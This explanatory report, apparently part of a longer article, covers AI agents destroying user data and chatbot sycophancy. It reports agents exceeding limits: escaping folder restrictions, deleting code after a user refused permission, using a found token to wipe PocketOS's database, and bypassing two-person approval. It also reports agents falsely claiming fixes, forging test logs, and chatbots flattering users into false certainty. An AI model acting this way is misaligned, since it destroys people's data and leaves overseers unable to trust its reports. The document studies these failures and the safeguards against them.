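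Agents can also stop following prohibitions over a long session. Al Hasan and Biswas classified 89 incidents, about 16%, as "contextual forgetting", in which the agent lost track of the state of the work and overrode constraints set earlier. These cases peaked at 22 in September 2025 and fell to five in January 2026. The drop may be due to newer models that can handle longer sessions, but users didn't consistently report which model they were using.

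Enforced rules can have gaps as well, and 18.3% of the incidents involved an agent that got around an access restriction. One agent was restricted to a single folder but edited another project by using a file path that led out of the folder. In another case, a user was building a filter to block offensive usernames. The agent treated the filter's word list as offensive content and deleted the code, even though the user had chosen "no" when asked for permission. Al Hasan and Biswas blame the model's safety training. But a model can't delete anything unless the harness, the software around it, runs the command, so the harness must have let the command through.

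An agent may also have more access than its user realises. Ticong (2026) reports in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* that the agent that deleted PocketOS's database had found an access token in an unrelated file.

### What the agent says it did

Claude Opus 5 reported its mistake accurately, but many agents in the GitHub study did not. In 15.7% of the incidents, the agent claimed without support that it had done something, such as completing a repair or investigating a problem. Al Hasan and Biswas call this "deception" based only on the observable output, without making any claim about the model's intent. In 9.7%, the agent forged evidence, such as a log of a test that never ran. In another 9.1%, it gave false assurance, presenting flawed or unchecked work in a tone that discouraged the user from checking. Some incidents may have had more than one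 of these labels, so the combined share could be from 16% to 35%.

One developer told an agent, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent falsely claimed that it had reversed the change and that a comparison of the files showed no differences. Another agent replaced working code, caused a crash and then made up a history of changes to explain it.

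These rates may be too high or too low for agents in general, and it is hard to tell which. False claims make people angry enough to file issues, which would raise the rates, but nobody reports a false claim they believe, which would lower them.

Al Hasan and Biswas recommend that tools tie an agent's claims to records of what happened, such as the commands it ran and the files it changed. This could work well for deletions. If the harness listed deleted files from its own log, the list would be correct even when the model's summary left them out. The user would then find out while there might still be time to recover the files.

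### Benchmarks of accidental damage

Unlike bug reports, a benchmark can show how often agents cause damage when they all receive the same task. *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures "harmful success", in which an agent completes the task correctly but also does harm that the user didn't ask for.

The researchers started with 200 scripting tasks. A language model made a small change to the wording of each task, either leaving something unspecified or giving the agent more discretion, and wrote a test for one kind of damage. Another model then attempted the task without seeing the tests. If it completed the task and caused the damage, the researchers kept the task. Otherwise the first model tried again, up to five times in all. Using several combinations of models, the researchers collected 1,046 candidates and kept the 150 that two judge models had rated best.

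One task is to add the contents of a second file to a first and renumber the lines. The changed version also requires that the script can be run again without adding the same content twice. An agent achieved this by emptying the second file. The first file came out as requested, but the user lost the contents of a file they had never asked to change. About half of the 150 tasks involve deleting, wiping or truncating data.

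The researchers then tested four stronger models that had played no part in building the benchmark.

| Model | Completed the task | Completed it with the damage | Completed it without the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |

Every task is in the benchmark because an earlier agent caused the damage it tests for, so these rates don't measure how often agents cause such damage in everyday use. The results do show that the stronger models still make many of the same mistakes. Claude Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8, but the results don't cover newer models that have since come out.

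The set-up also made damage more likely in one respect, because the agents had instructions to keep working until they had solved the task. If one stopped early, it received an automatic message to proceed using its best judgement. In everyday use, a cautious agent could have asked the user whether the second file mattered.

What counts as damage is also somewhat uncertain. Human reviewers checked 25 of the 150 tasks and judged 16% of them invalid, for example because the supposed harm came from a reasonable reading of the request. Even if 16% of all the tasks are invalid, and the agents were marked as causing damage in every one of those, they would still have caused damage in about half of the valid tasks. But each test looks for only one kind of harm, so the agents may have done other damage that nobody counted.

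Chen and colleagues list four other benchmarks from 2026 on related problems. OverEager-Bench tests for actions outside the scope of a harmless request, and SABER tests for unsafe changes to a project's files. UnderSpecBench gives agents vague instructions for managing software systems, and ClashBench tests whether an agent will disrupt a task that is already running in order to finish its own. Chen and colleagues report that in all four, agents that complete a task do not necessarily complete it safely.

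## What decides whether deleted data can be recovered

A user can recover data that an agent deleted only if a copy survives. If the credentials the agent used also give access to that copy, the same command may destroy both. The copy must also be recent enough to be useful, and someone who can restore it has to know it exists. Replit's rollback worked, for example, but the agent had told Jason Lemkin that it wouldn't.

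Engineers use two numbers to describe how well a backup protects data. The recovery point is the age of the copy at the time of the loss, since everything newer is gone. The recovery time is how long it takes to get the data back into use. *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide from Railway, a company that hosts databases and other software, opens by warning that a "backup you have never restored is unverified." It therefore advises customers to measure both numbers by restoring a backup into a scratch database.

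### What each kind of copy survives

| Kind of copy | How it works | What it survives | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycle bin | The computer moves a deleted file to a holding folder | Deletion by mouse click or from most applications | Terminal commands, which usually bypass it |
| Soft delete | A service hides deleted data for a set time before destroying it | Deletion by any route that has the delay | The end of the set time, or a route without the delay |
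| Version history | Software keeps earlier states of a file | Unwanted edits, and deletion if the history is somewhere else | Deletion of the place that holds the history |
| Snapshot | A system records the state of a whole disk at one moment, usually alongside the disk | Bad edits and deleted files or tables | Deletion of the disk together with its snapshots |
| Backup | The owner or the host keeps a separate copy in another place | Deletion or failure of the original | Age, an undetected fault, or credentials that reach both places |

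Product names don't always match these definitions. Railway keeps databases on volumes, which are virtual disks, and offers "volume backups" of them. But according to Railway's *Backups*, wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so they protect a customer only as well as snapshots do. Google Cloud's *About backups* uses "backups" to mean copies "stored independently from the volume", which a customer can restore to a new volume if the old one is gone. The difference matters when an agent deletes the snapshots too. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes an agent that wiped two and a half years of a website's records and the snapshots with them.

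Railway customers who use Postgres, a common type of database, can add two other kinds of copy. Point-in-time recovery keeps a continuous log of changes, so the customer can restore the database to the minute before a bad command, up to about four weeks back. A dump is an export of the whole database that the customer can store anywhere. If someone deletes the volume or the whole project, only a dump stored elsewhere survives. Customers have to set these up in advance, because point-in-time recovery cannot restore the database to a time before it was turned on.

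Services that sync files between devices, such as Dropbox and iCloud, copy a deletion on one device to the others, so syncing alone is not a backup. Users can still recover data from them because they also keep deleted files or earlier versions for a while.

### How PocketOS lost its database and got it back

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, gives the most detailed account of its data loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

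On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the software. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume at Railway, the company's host. To do this it needed a token, a string of characters that gives a program access to a service, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says the company did not know it could also delete volumes.

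The agent then sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, but the volume held the live database. The database was gone within nine seconds. As far as Crane could see, the backups were gone too, because Railway kept them on the same volume. The most recent copy he could find was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental businesses no longer had any record of their bookings. Crane restored the old backup, which got the software running again, and spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS's newest customers were missing from the database, but the payment system still billed them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover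 the missing three months of data.

The data turned out to be recoverable. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps off-site "disaster backups" of every database, whether or not the customer has set up any backups. The agent's request had also made the customer's own backups look unavailable on the dashboard. On Sunday, Crane announced that the data was back. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

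Railway's statements leave some doubt about whether the data came from the off-site copies or from customer backups that had only seemed to be gone. Either way, a good copy existed throughout, so most of the delay came from reaching someone who knew about it and could restore it.

Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views within a week, which may have helped. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer had asked for help after a similar accident (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgres volume lost*). Two volumes were in conflict, and the customer deleted the wrong one through the same programming interface. Asked whether Railway had any copy, an employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and did not mention disaster backups.

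### Why the dashboard had a grace period and the programming interface had none

The same employee explained that customers who deleted a volume on Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Railway queued the deletion and emailed them a link to restore the volume. But when a program deleted a volume through Railway's API, the interface software uses to send commands to the service, Railway destroyed the volume immediately.

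According to Abdelwahab, scripts had come to depend on the API carrying out valid commands immediately. Protecting only the dashboard made some sense, because engineers usually write and test scripts beforehand, while people using a dashboard sometimes click on the wrong thing. That reasoning doesn't hold for agents, which use the interface built for scripts but decide what to do as they go along. Cooper called the route the agent had used a "legacy endpoint", an old part of the API that lacked the delay.

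Railway then gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay and started delaying backup deletions too. An employee confirmed the API change to a customer, sungkhum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* Abdelwahab also promised that Railway would make it clearer how much access each type of token gives.

The delay applies to deleting a volume, but data on a volume can be destroyed in other ways. In May, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss* having accidentally replaced a database volume. According to the reply, the delay covers the old volume if it was deleted but not if it was wiped. In September, another customer posted *Volume data loss* after finding a live app's tables empty. The volume was intact, so there was no deletion to reverse, and the customer had never set up backups. Claude Opus 5's accident with Prisma also emptied a database without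 deleting the disk, so a delay on disk deletion would not have helped there either.

### Seven losses compared

| Case | What was lost | Which copy survived | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Antigravity, 2025 | Everything on a D: drive, including photos and other media | None known | Very little |
| Claude Cowork | More than 15,000 family photographs | iCloud Drive's 30-day store of deleted files | The photographs |
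| OpenClaw, February 2026 | More than 200 emails | Gmail's trash, if the agent used it | Unknown |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The live database and, apparently, its backups | A three-month-old backup and the host's own copies | Apparently everything, after about two days |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | 48,218 working files and their history | A list of file names | No known recovery |
| Swedish television season, October 2026 | The finished edit | The raw footage | None of the edit |
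| Law professor's notes, November 2026 | A syllabus and a year of lecture notes | Dropbox's version history | The files |

The best outcomes came from copies that the agent could not delete. On 4 November, William Baude of the University of Chicago asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year's notes on constitutional law. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that the files were recovered through Dropbox. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, attributes the recovery to Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach.

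Nick Davidov, the venture capitalist whose wife's photographs Claude Cowork deleted, also had a copy but didn't know it. He had given the agent permission to remove temporary Office files. The agent deleted the photographs through the terminal, so they never reached the Trash, and standard recovery tools failed, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. Particle.news's *VC Says Anthropic's Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos* adds that iCloud had already synchronised the change and that there was no backup in Time Machine, Apple's backup program. But iCloud Drive keeps deleted files for 30 days, and Apple's support staff told Davidov where to find them. He would have lost the photographs if he hadn't restored them within that period.

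Antigravity's user, a photographer and designer called Tassos M, was less fortunate. He was building a program to sort photos when the agent tried to clear the project's temporary files. How-To Geek's *Google Antigravity IDE deleted someone's entire drive* (2025) reports that an error in the file path made the command apply to the whole drive. The command also turned off the confirmation prompt and bypassed the Recycle Bin. Tassos tried Recuva, a program that searches a disk for the remains of deleted files, but it could not recover most of the media. *CRITICAL BUG*, another user's July 2026 post on Google's developer forum, reports that Antigravity irreversibly wiped a C: drive.

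The developer who lost 48,000 files in September 2026 had a version history in Git, the standard program for recording changes to code, but the AI agent, Claude Code, was able to delete it. The agent was rebuilding a test copy of the project that contained 614 links to live folders. Antipov reports that it deleted about 55,550 files, when it was meant to delete only some 7,300. Git's index survived, so the program could still list thousands of files by name, but the agent had deleted the stored contents needed to restore them. Other developers criticised the lack of a remote copy, SC Media UK reports. TechRadar notes that the story rests on a Reddit post that is no longer online.

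In the Swedish case, the backup failed. The newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent deleted the finished season of *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before its planned premiere on 22 November. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, quotes a different explanation from Mia Lindqvist, programme director of the channel TV4. She blamed the "human factor" and said that no agent had acted independently, which does not quite rule out that AI was involved. The raw footage survives, but Mastiff has to edit the whole season again, and TV4 has moved the premiere to next year.

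It is less clear whether the deleted emails in the email case could be recovered. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had told OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete and then wait for her approval. It had done this well for weeks on a small test inbox, but when she connected it to her main one, it deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026). She could not stop it from her phone. In messages quoted by IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026), she told the agent that it had stopped only when she shut down its processes on the computer. According to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*, deleted messages stay in the trash for 30 days, so Yue could probably have recovered hers unless the agent deleted them permanently.

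### Who was at fault at PocketOS

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and PocketOS had written safety rules into its own project settings, but neither stopped the agent. Crane considered Railway's failures worse because they were built into the service. One request could destroy live data without confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the data, and a token for managing domains could delete a database.

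Railway answered that the request included a valid token, and that the API carried it out as it would have for any script. That is true, but it doesn't address Crane's objection, which was to what the token and the API allowed. Abdelwahab concedes part of the point. He writes that Railway did offer narrower tokens, but customers could not easily tell which type to choose, and the easiest choice gave more access than the work required.

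Crane was therefore wrong that every Railway token had unlimited power. But the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited only in where they work, for example to one project, and not in what they can do there. A token for managing domains in the live project might still have been able to delete the live database. Crane wanted tokens that also limit the type of operation.

Other people blamed Crane. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* criticises PocketOS for using the agent on live infrastructure rather than in a test environment. The Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blames the loss on a decision to give the agent access to production. A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) asked why anyone would let an agent run the delete command.

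By Crane's account, nobody decided to do that. The agent was working in staging and found a powerful key that someone had left in a file. Leaving the key there was still a mistake, since an agent may use any credential it can read. Relying on Railway's backups was also a mistake, because Railway had stated in its documentation that they would not survive a wiped volume. Crane later told ABC News, "I thought we were protected."

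Madden's argument that such disasters are failures of tools has some support, since antjanlaban had lost a database to the same command, apparently without an agent. A safer API would have protected both customers. But the unsafe API doesn't explain why the agent searched for a key to delete a volume that nobody had asked it to touch.

Cursor could have prevented the loss by blocking the command, Railway by delaying the deletion, and PocketOS by removing the token, so showing that one was at fault does not clear the others. The delay was the most valuable of these measures because one change at Railway protected all its customers, including those who make mistakes with their tokens.

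### Which safeguards would have changed the outcome

A soft delete would have spared PocketOS almost all of its trouble, because Crane noticed the loss immediately and alerted Railway within ten minutes. Soft deletes saved the Davidovs' photographs and may have protected Yue's emails. Agents that work on personal computers could offer similar protection by moving files to the recycle bin instead of erasing them. That would probably have saved Tassos's drive and perhaps the 48,000 files. But a soft delete helps only people who notice the loss before the data is permanently erased, and the translator in the invented example didn't notice for a month that her father's letters were gone.

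Narrow permissions can prevent a loss when the task doesn't require the dangerous action. Yue wanted only suggestions, so the agent needed permission to read her email but not to delete it. Antigravity needed access to only one project folder. How-To Geek recommends running such agents in a container or a virtual machine, a closed-off environment within a computer. This would have kept the command from reaching the rest of the drive. Narrow permissions would have helped Baude less, because an agent can't renumber pages without permission to change the document.

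The limits also have to apply to the agent itself, whatever its user is allowed to do. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. The agent bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

A recent, working backup that the agent can't reach would have helped in more of these cases than any other measure, because it works however the deletion happened. It would have restored the D: drive, the 48,000 files and the Swedish season, the cases with the worst outcomes. With a nightly dump stored elsewhere, PocketOS would have lost a day's bookings at most, and Crane would not have had to wait for Railway. But someone has to set up and test the backup, and it can't restore work done since the last copy.

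Confirmation prompts are less dependable. Yue's request for confirmation was only an instruction in the conversation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* links the failure to compaction, in which the software condenses a long session to fit what the model can process. This may have removed the instruction. Antigravity has a "Turbo mode" that runs commands without asking, and one commenter suspected that Tassos had turned it on. Crane therefore asks for confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. This would probably have saved his database, since a person would have seen the request before Railway acted on it.

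Even a prompt that a person must answer is useful only if it shows what the command will destroy. Davidov gave permission, but only for temporary files. The new version of Prisma partly solves this. When an update would destroy data, Prisma stops and lists the destructive operations, and consent covers only those operations, although an agent can still give the consent itself. In the case of the 48,000 files, a person asked only whether to clear the test folder would probably have said yes, but most people would have stopped if the prompt had shown 48,218 deletions outside that folder.

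## Why chatbots agree with their users

A chatbot that praises a worthless equation, as in the invented case of the warehouse worker, may be giving the kind of answer its training rewarded, whereas an agent that deletes the wrong folder has made a mistake in carrying out a task. Researchers can partly trace the cause of sycophancy and write the central step as a short formula.

### How a slight bias in ratings grows

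A reward model, like the one OpenAI trained for GPT-3, learns to score answers from people's choices between them. The usual formula linking scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Under this formula, the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. The chance is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% if A leads by one point. Training uses the formula to estimate the scores that best fit the choices people made.

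The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher, while keeping it fairly close to its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the ideal result of this step (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback):

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is how hard the training pushes toward high scores.

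Suppose that before this training, a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief half the time and corrects it the other half. Raters are slightly biased toward agreement and pick the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons. The reward model then scores agreement higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.20 × β).

| Training pressure (β) | Odds of agreeing | Share of replies that agree |
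|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 10 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how raters who prefer agreement in 55 of 100 comparisons can lead a chatbot to agree in 88 of 100 replies.

This kind of training can only amplify a tendency the chatbot already has. If the chatbot had agreed once in a thousand replies, the same training with β at 10 would raise that to less than 1%. A chatbot should therefore be less likely to give in to a user about a well-known fact than about a question where it could easily have agreed or disagreed, such as whether a business idea is any good. Even if raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, training may not make the chatbot agree more, because a few corrections so good that raters almost always choose them can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement.

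Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, even when they don't share the user's belief. Or they might hold the same mistaken belief, so the agreeing answer looks correct to them. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worst when people rate answers to their own requests, but they haven't tested this.

Researchers tested reward models that anyone can download. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers produced more agreement, and the effect grew with the number of answers to choose from. On the other questions, which were the majority, the same procedure produced less agreement.

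One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.20 would cancel the raters' bias and leave the chatbot agreeing half the time, as it did before. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of the right size prevents the increase in agreement with the least change to everything else the chatbot learned. But developers need a program that detects agreement, which is hard to build because users often only hint at what they believe. A chatbot can also endorse a belief without stating it, by mentioning only the facts that support it. If the detector is unreliable, the chatbot may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

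### Conversation history, memory and persona

A chatbot computes each reply from the whole conversation, so a user who keeps insisting adds more text that points toward agreement. Even a brief challenge can change an answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which ten models sorted items into categories. When the researchers replied "are you sure?", the models changed 46% of their answers. Some of those first answers may have been wrong, but the question gave the models no new reason to change them.

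In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users who pressed a chatbot over five messages. They found that 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the chatbot's first reply. That share would have been 80% if the failures had been spread evenly across the five replies, and some of the difference may be due to the simulated users' plans, which were designed to keep up the pressure. Still, the most common failure was giving up a sound position when the user had offered no new evidence, which a single-question test can't detect.

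Memory carries this influence between conversations. Many chatbots store notes about a user and add them to later conversations, so a belief the user mentioned last month can affect today's answer. There is less evidence for this effect. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase.

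A chatbot's persona, the character and tone its developers give it, also affects how readily it agrees with users. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compared models before and after training for warmth. The researchers asked each version the same questions with and without a wrong answer from the user, such as "I think the answer is X", to separate the errors caused by the user's belief from those the model would have made anyway. According to the paper, training for warmth can increase both kinds of error.

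The wording of a request also affects the reply. *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute made sycophantic replies less likely by turning users' statements into questions. Daniel Khashabi, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told O'Brien that more emphatic users get more sycophantic answers. The warehouse worker might have had a more useful reply if he had asked what was wrong with the equation without mentioning that it was his.

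### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

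The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, more recent data and an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each had looked like an improvement on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that feedback from the buttons had probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse. In a shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

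The people who press those buttons also wrote the messages, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement produces the strongest bias. The episode fits their suspicion but doesn't confirm it, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a test of each change.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before the release. Its automated tests gave good results, but none of those that could influence a release measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users with the new version seemed to like it, but this kind of test is bad at detecting sycophancy because people often give a chatbot good ratings for flattering them. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable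 numbers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the metrics look good.

OpenAI rolled back the faulty GPT-4o update within days but kept the model in ChatGPT. It withdrew GPT-4o months later, when GPT-5 came out, then brought it back because some paying customers missed its conversational style and warmth. On 13 February 2026, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, though *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (OpenAI, 2026) says that developers could still use it in their own software. That January announcement does not give sycophancy as a reason. It says that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models offered similar warmth.

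### What agreement does to people who ask for advice

GPT-4o was an extreme case, but other models also take the user's side more than people do. The best-known measurements are in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). *Science* published an expanded version in March 2026, but the details below come from the 2025 preprint unless another source is named.

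The researchers used three sets of prompts to test 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and several open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team.

| Prompts | Number | How often people endorsed the user | How often the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | 47 points more |
| Reddit posts whose author the community judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0%, because of how the researchers chose the posts | 51% |
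| Statements describing harmful or irresponsible acts | More than 6,000 | Not measured | 47% |

The human answers in the first set came from Reddit users and professional advice columnists. The preprint describes the models' rate as "47% higher", which seems to mean 47 percentage points (about 86% against 39%), because its chart shows differences from the human rate. Stanford Report's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the published figure for the first two sets as 49% more often than humans, which looks like the average of 47 and 51.

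In one of the Reddit cases O'Brien describes, the user had left litter hanging from a branch in a park with no bins. ChatGPT blamed the park and called the user "commendable" for looking for a bin. Reddit users replied that visitors should take their litter home.

The first result is stronger than the second. For the Reddit posts, the models could answer only that the poster was or wasn't at fault, so a model choosing at random would have sided with the poster about half the time. A rate of 51% could reflect poor moral judgement as much as flattery. The first result is also limited, because the researchers counted only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected what the user had done, which left 885 of the 3,027 answers for a typical model. They report that the pattern held when they counted the other answers in various ways.

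The preprint includes two experiments on how such answers affect people. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from Reddit and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as justified, and the rest to a version instructed to treat their actions as unjustified. According to Fortune (2026), participants then had to write a letter to the other person.

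| Agreeable reply compared with critical reply | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the reply | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Willingness to use the chatbot again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

People also trusted the agreeable chatbot more, by 6% to 9% depending on the measure. According to The Decoder, the published version has three experiments with 2,405 participants, and neither a neutral tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI weakened the effect. The content of the advice therefore seems to matter more than a friendly tone.

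The smaller effects, from the real conflicts, are probably a better guide to ordinary use. But they are only differences between an agreeable chatbot and one instructed to find fault. No comparison group went without a chatbot, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the agreeable chatbot making people stubborn and how much from the critical one making them sorry. The main results are also based on what people said they intended to do, which may differ from what they did.

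*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared decisions people made with and without a chatbot. About 1,500 participants faced a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then talked to a chatbot for a few minutes. The chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together when they talked to the chatbot than when they didn't. If people had taken the chatbot's considerations at face value, their choices should have moved further apart, as 82% of the 249 researchers in a separate survey had predicted.

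The most likely explanation is that the chatbot also supplied useful facts and counterarguments, and that people partly discounted its flattery. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot much more sycophantic, so that 77% of the considerations it raised supported the user, almost all of the benefit disappeared, though its users still ended up no further apart than people who decided alone.

The two studies also seem to disagree about what users like, but they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with criticism. Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary agreement with an exaggerated form, and their participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. People may well enjoy some agreement and find too much of it annoying, which would give companies a reason to keep chatbots agreeable but not to keep making them more so. Conlon and Schwardmann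 also sent their opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend toward greater sycophancy over time.

These results are a reason to doubt that a sycophantic chatbot always leaves people worse off than no chatbot. But an investment decision is different from a quarrel with a sister, where the chatbot gets only one side of the story and may have no overlooked fact to point out. The conversations also lasted only about three minutes, so we can learn little from them about someone who discusses the same idea every evening for weeks.

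### How repeated agreement can build certainty

Some users become more and more certain of a false belief over a long exchange, which researchers call a delusional spiral. A simple calculation illustrates how this could happen without any single reply being very persuasive.

Suppose the warehouse worker starts out thinking his equation has a 1% chance of being right, which is odds of 1 to 99. He treats each agreement from the chatbot as twice as likely if the equation is right as if it is wrong, so each one doubles his odds. After five agreements, they are 32 to 99, or about 24%. After ten, they are 1,024 to 99, or about 91%. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, its agreement is not evidence, and he should still put the chance at 1%.

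The worker's mistake is to treat the chatbot as an independent judge. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, ask whether someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence could still end up in a spiral. A Bayesian is someone who updates beliefs by the rules of probability, as in the calculation above. In their model, a simulated user wants to know which of two claims is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts at 50% for each. Every round has four steps:

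1. The user states an opinion, choosing each claim as often as her current confidence in it. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make it up. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
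4. The user updates her belief, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

A spiral counts as catastrophic if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the false claim within 100 rounds. With these settings, reaching that certainty takes twelve more reports supporting the false claim than supporting the true one. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π.

Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, but significantly more common when the chatbot was sycophantic in just 10% of rounds. When it was sycophantic in every round, half of the users ended up sure of the false claim. The chatbot has no aim of its own in this model. A user who happens to lean toward the false claim states it more often, so the chatbot supports it more often, and she leans further toward it. To check whether invented evidence alone was responsible, the researchers also simulated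 a chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also caused spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every level.

They then tested two remedies. The first was a chatbot that can choose what to report but must report only true evidence. Spirals became less common, but they still increased with π, because a sycophantic chatbot can select the evidence that supports the user's claim. With the numbers above, when the user states the false claim, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), and the sycophantic chatbot always reports a supporting piece. An impartial chatbot would report such evidence only 40% of the time. A chatbot can therefore mislead someone using only true statements, even if it links each one to a real source.

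The second remedy was to make the user aware that the chatbot may be sycophantic, so that she estimates how sycophantic it is as they talk. This worked much better. She did worst with moderately sycophantic chatbots, because she easily detected extreme flattery. When the researchers combined the two remedies, she was in more danger from the truthful chatbot than from one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to recognise than invention.

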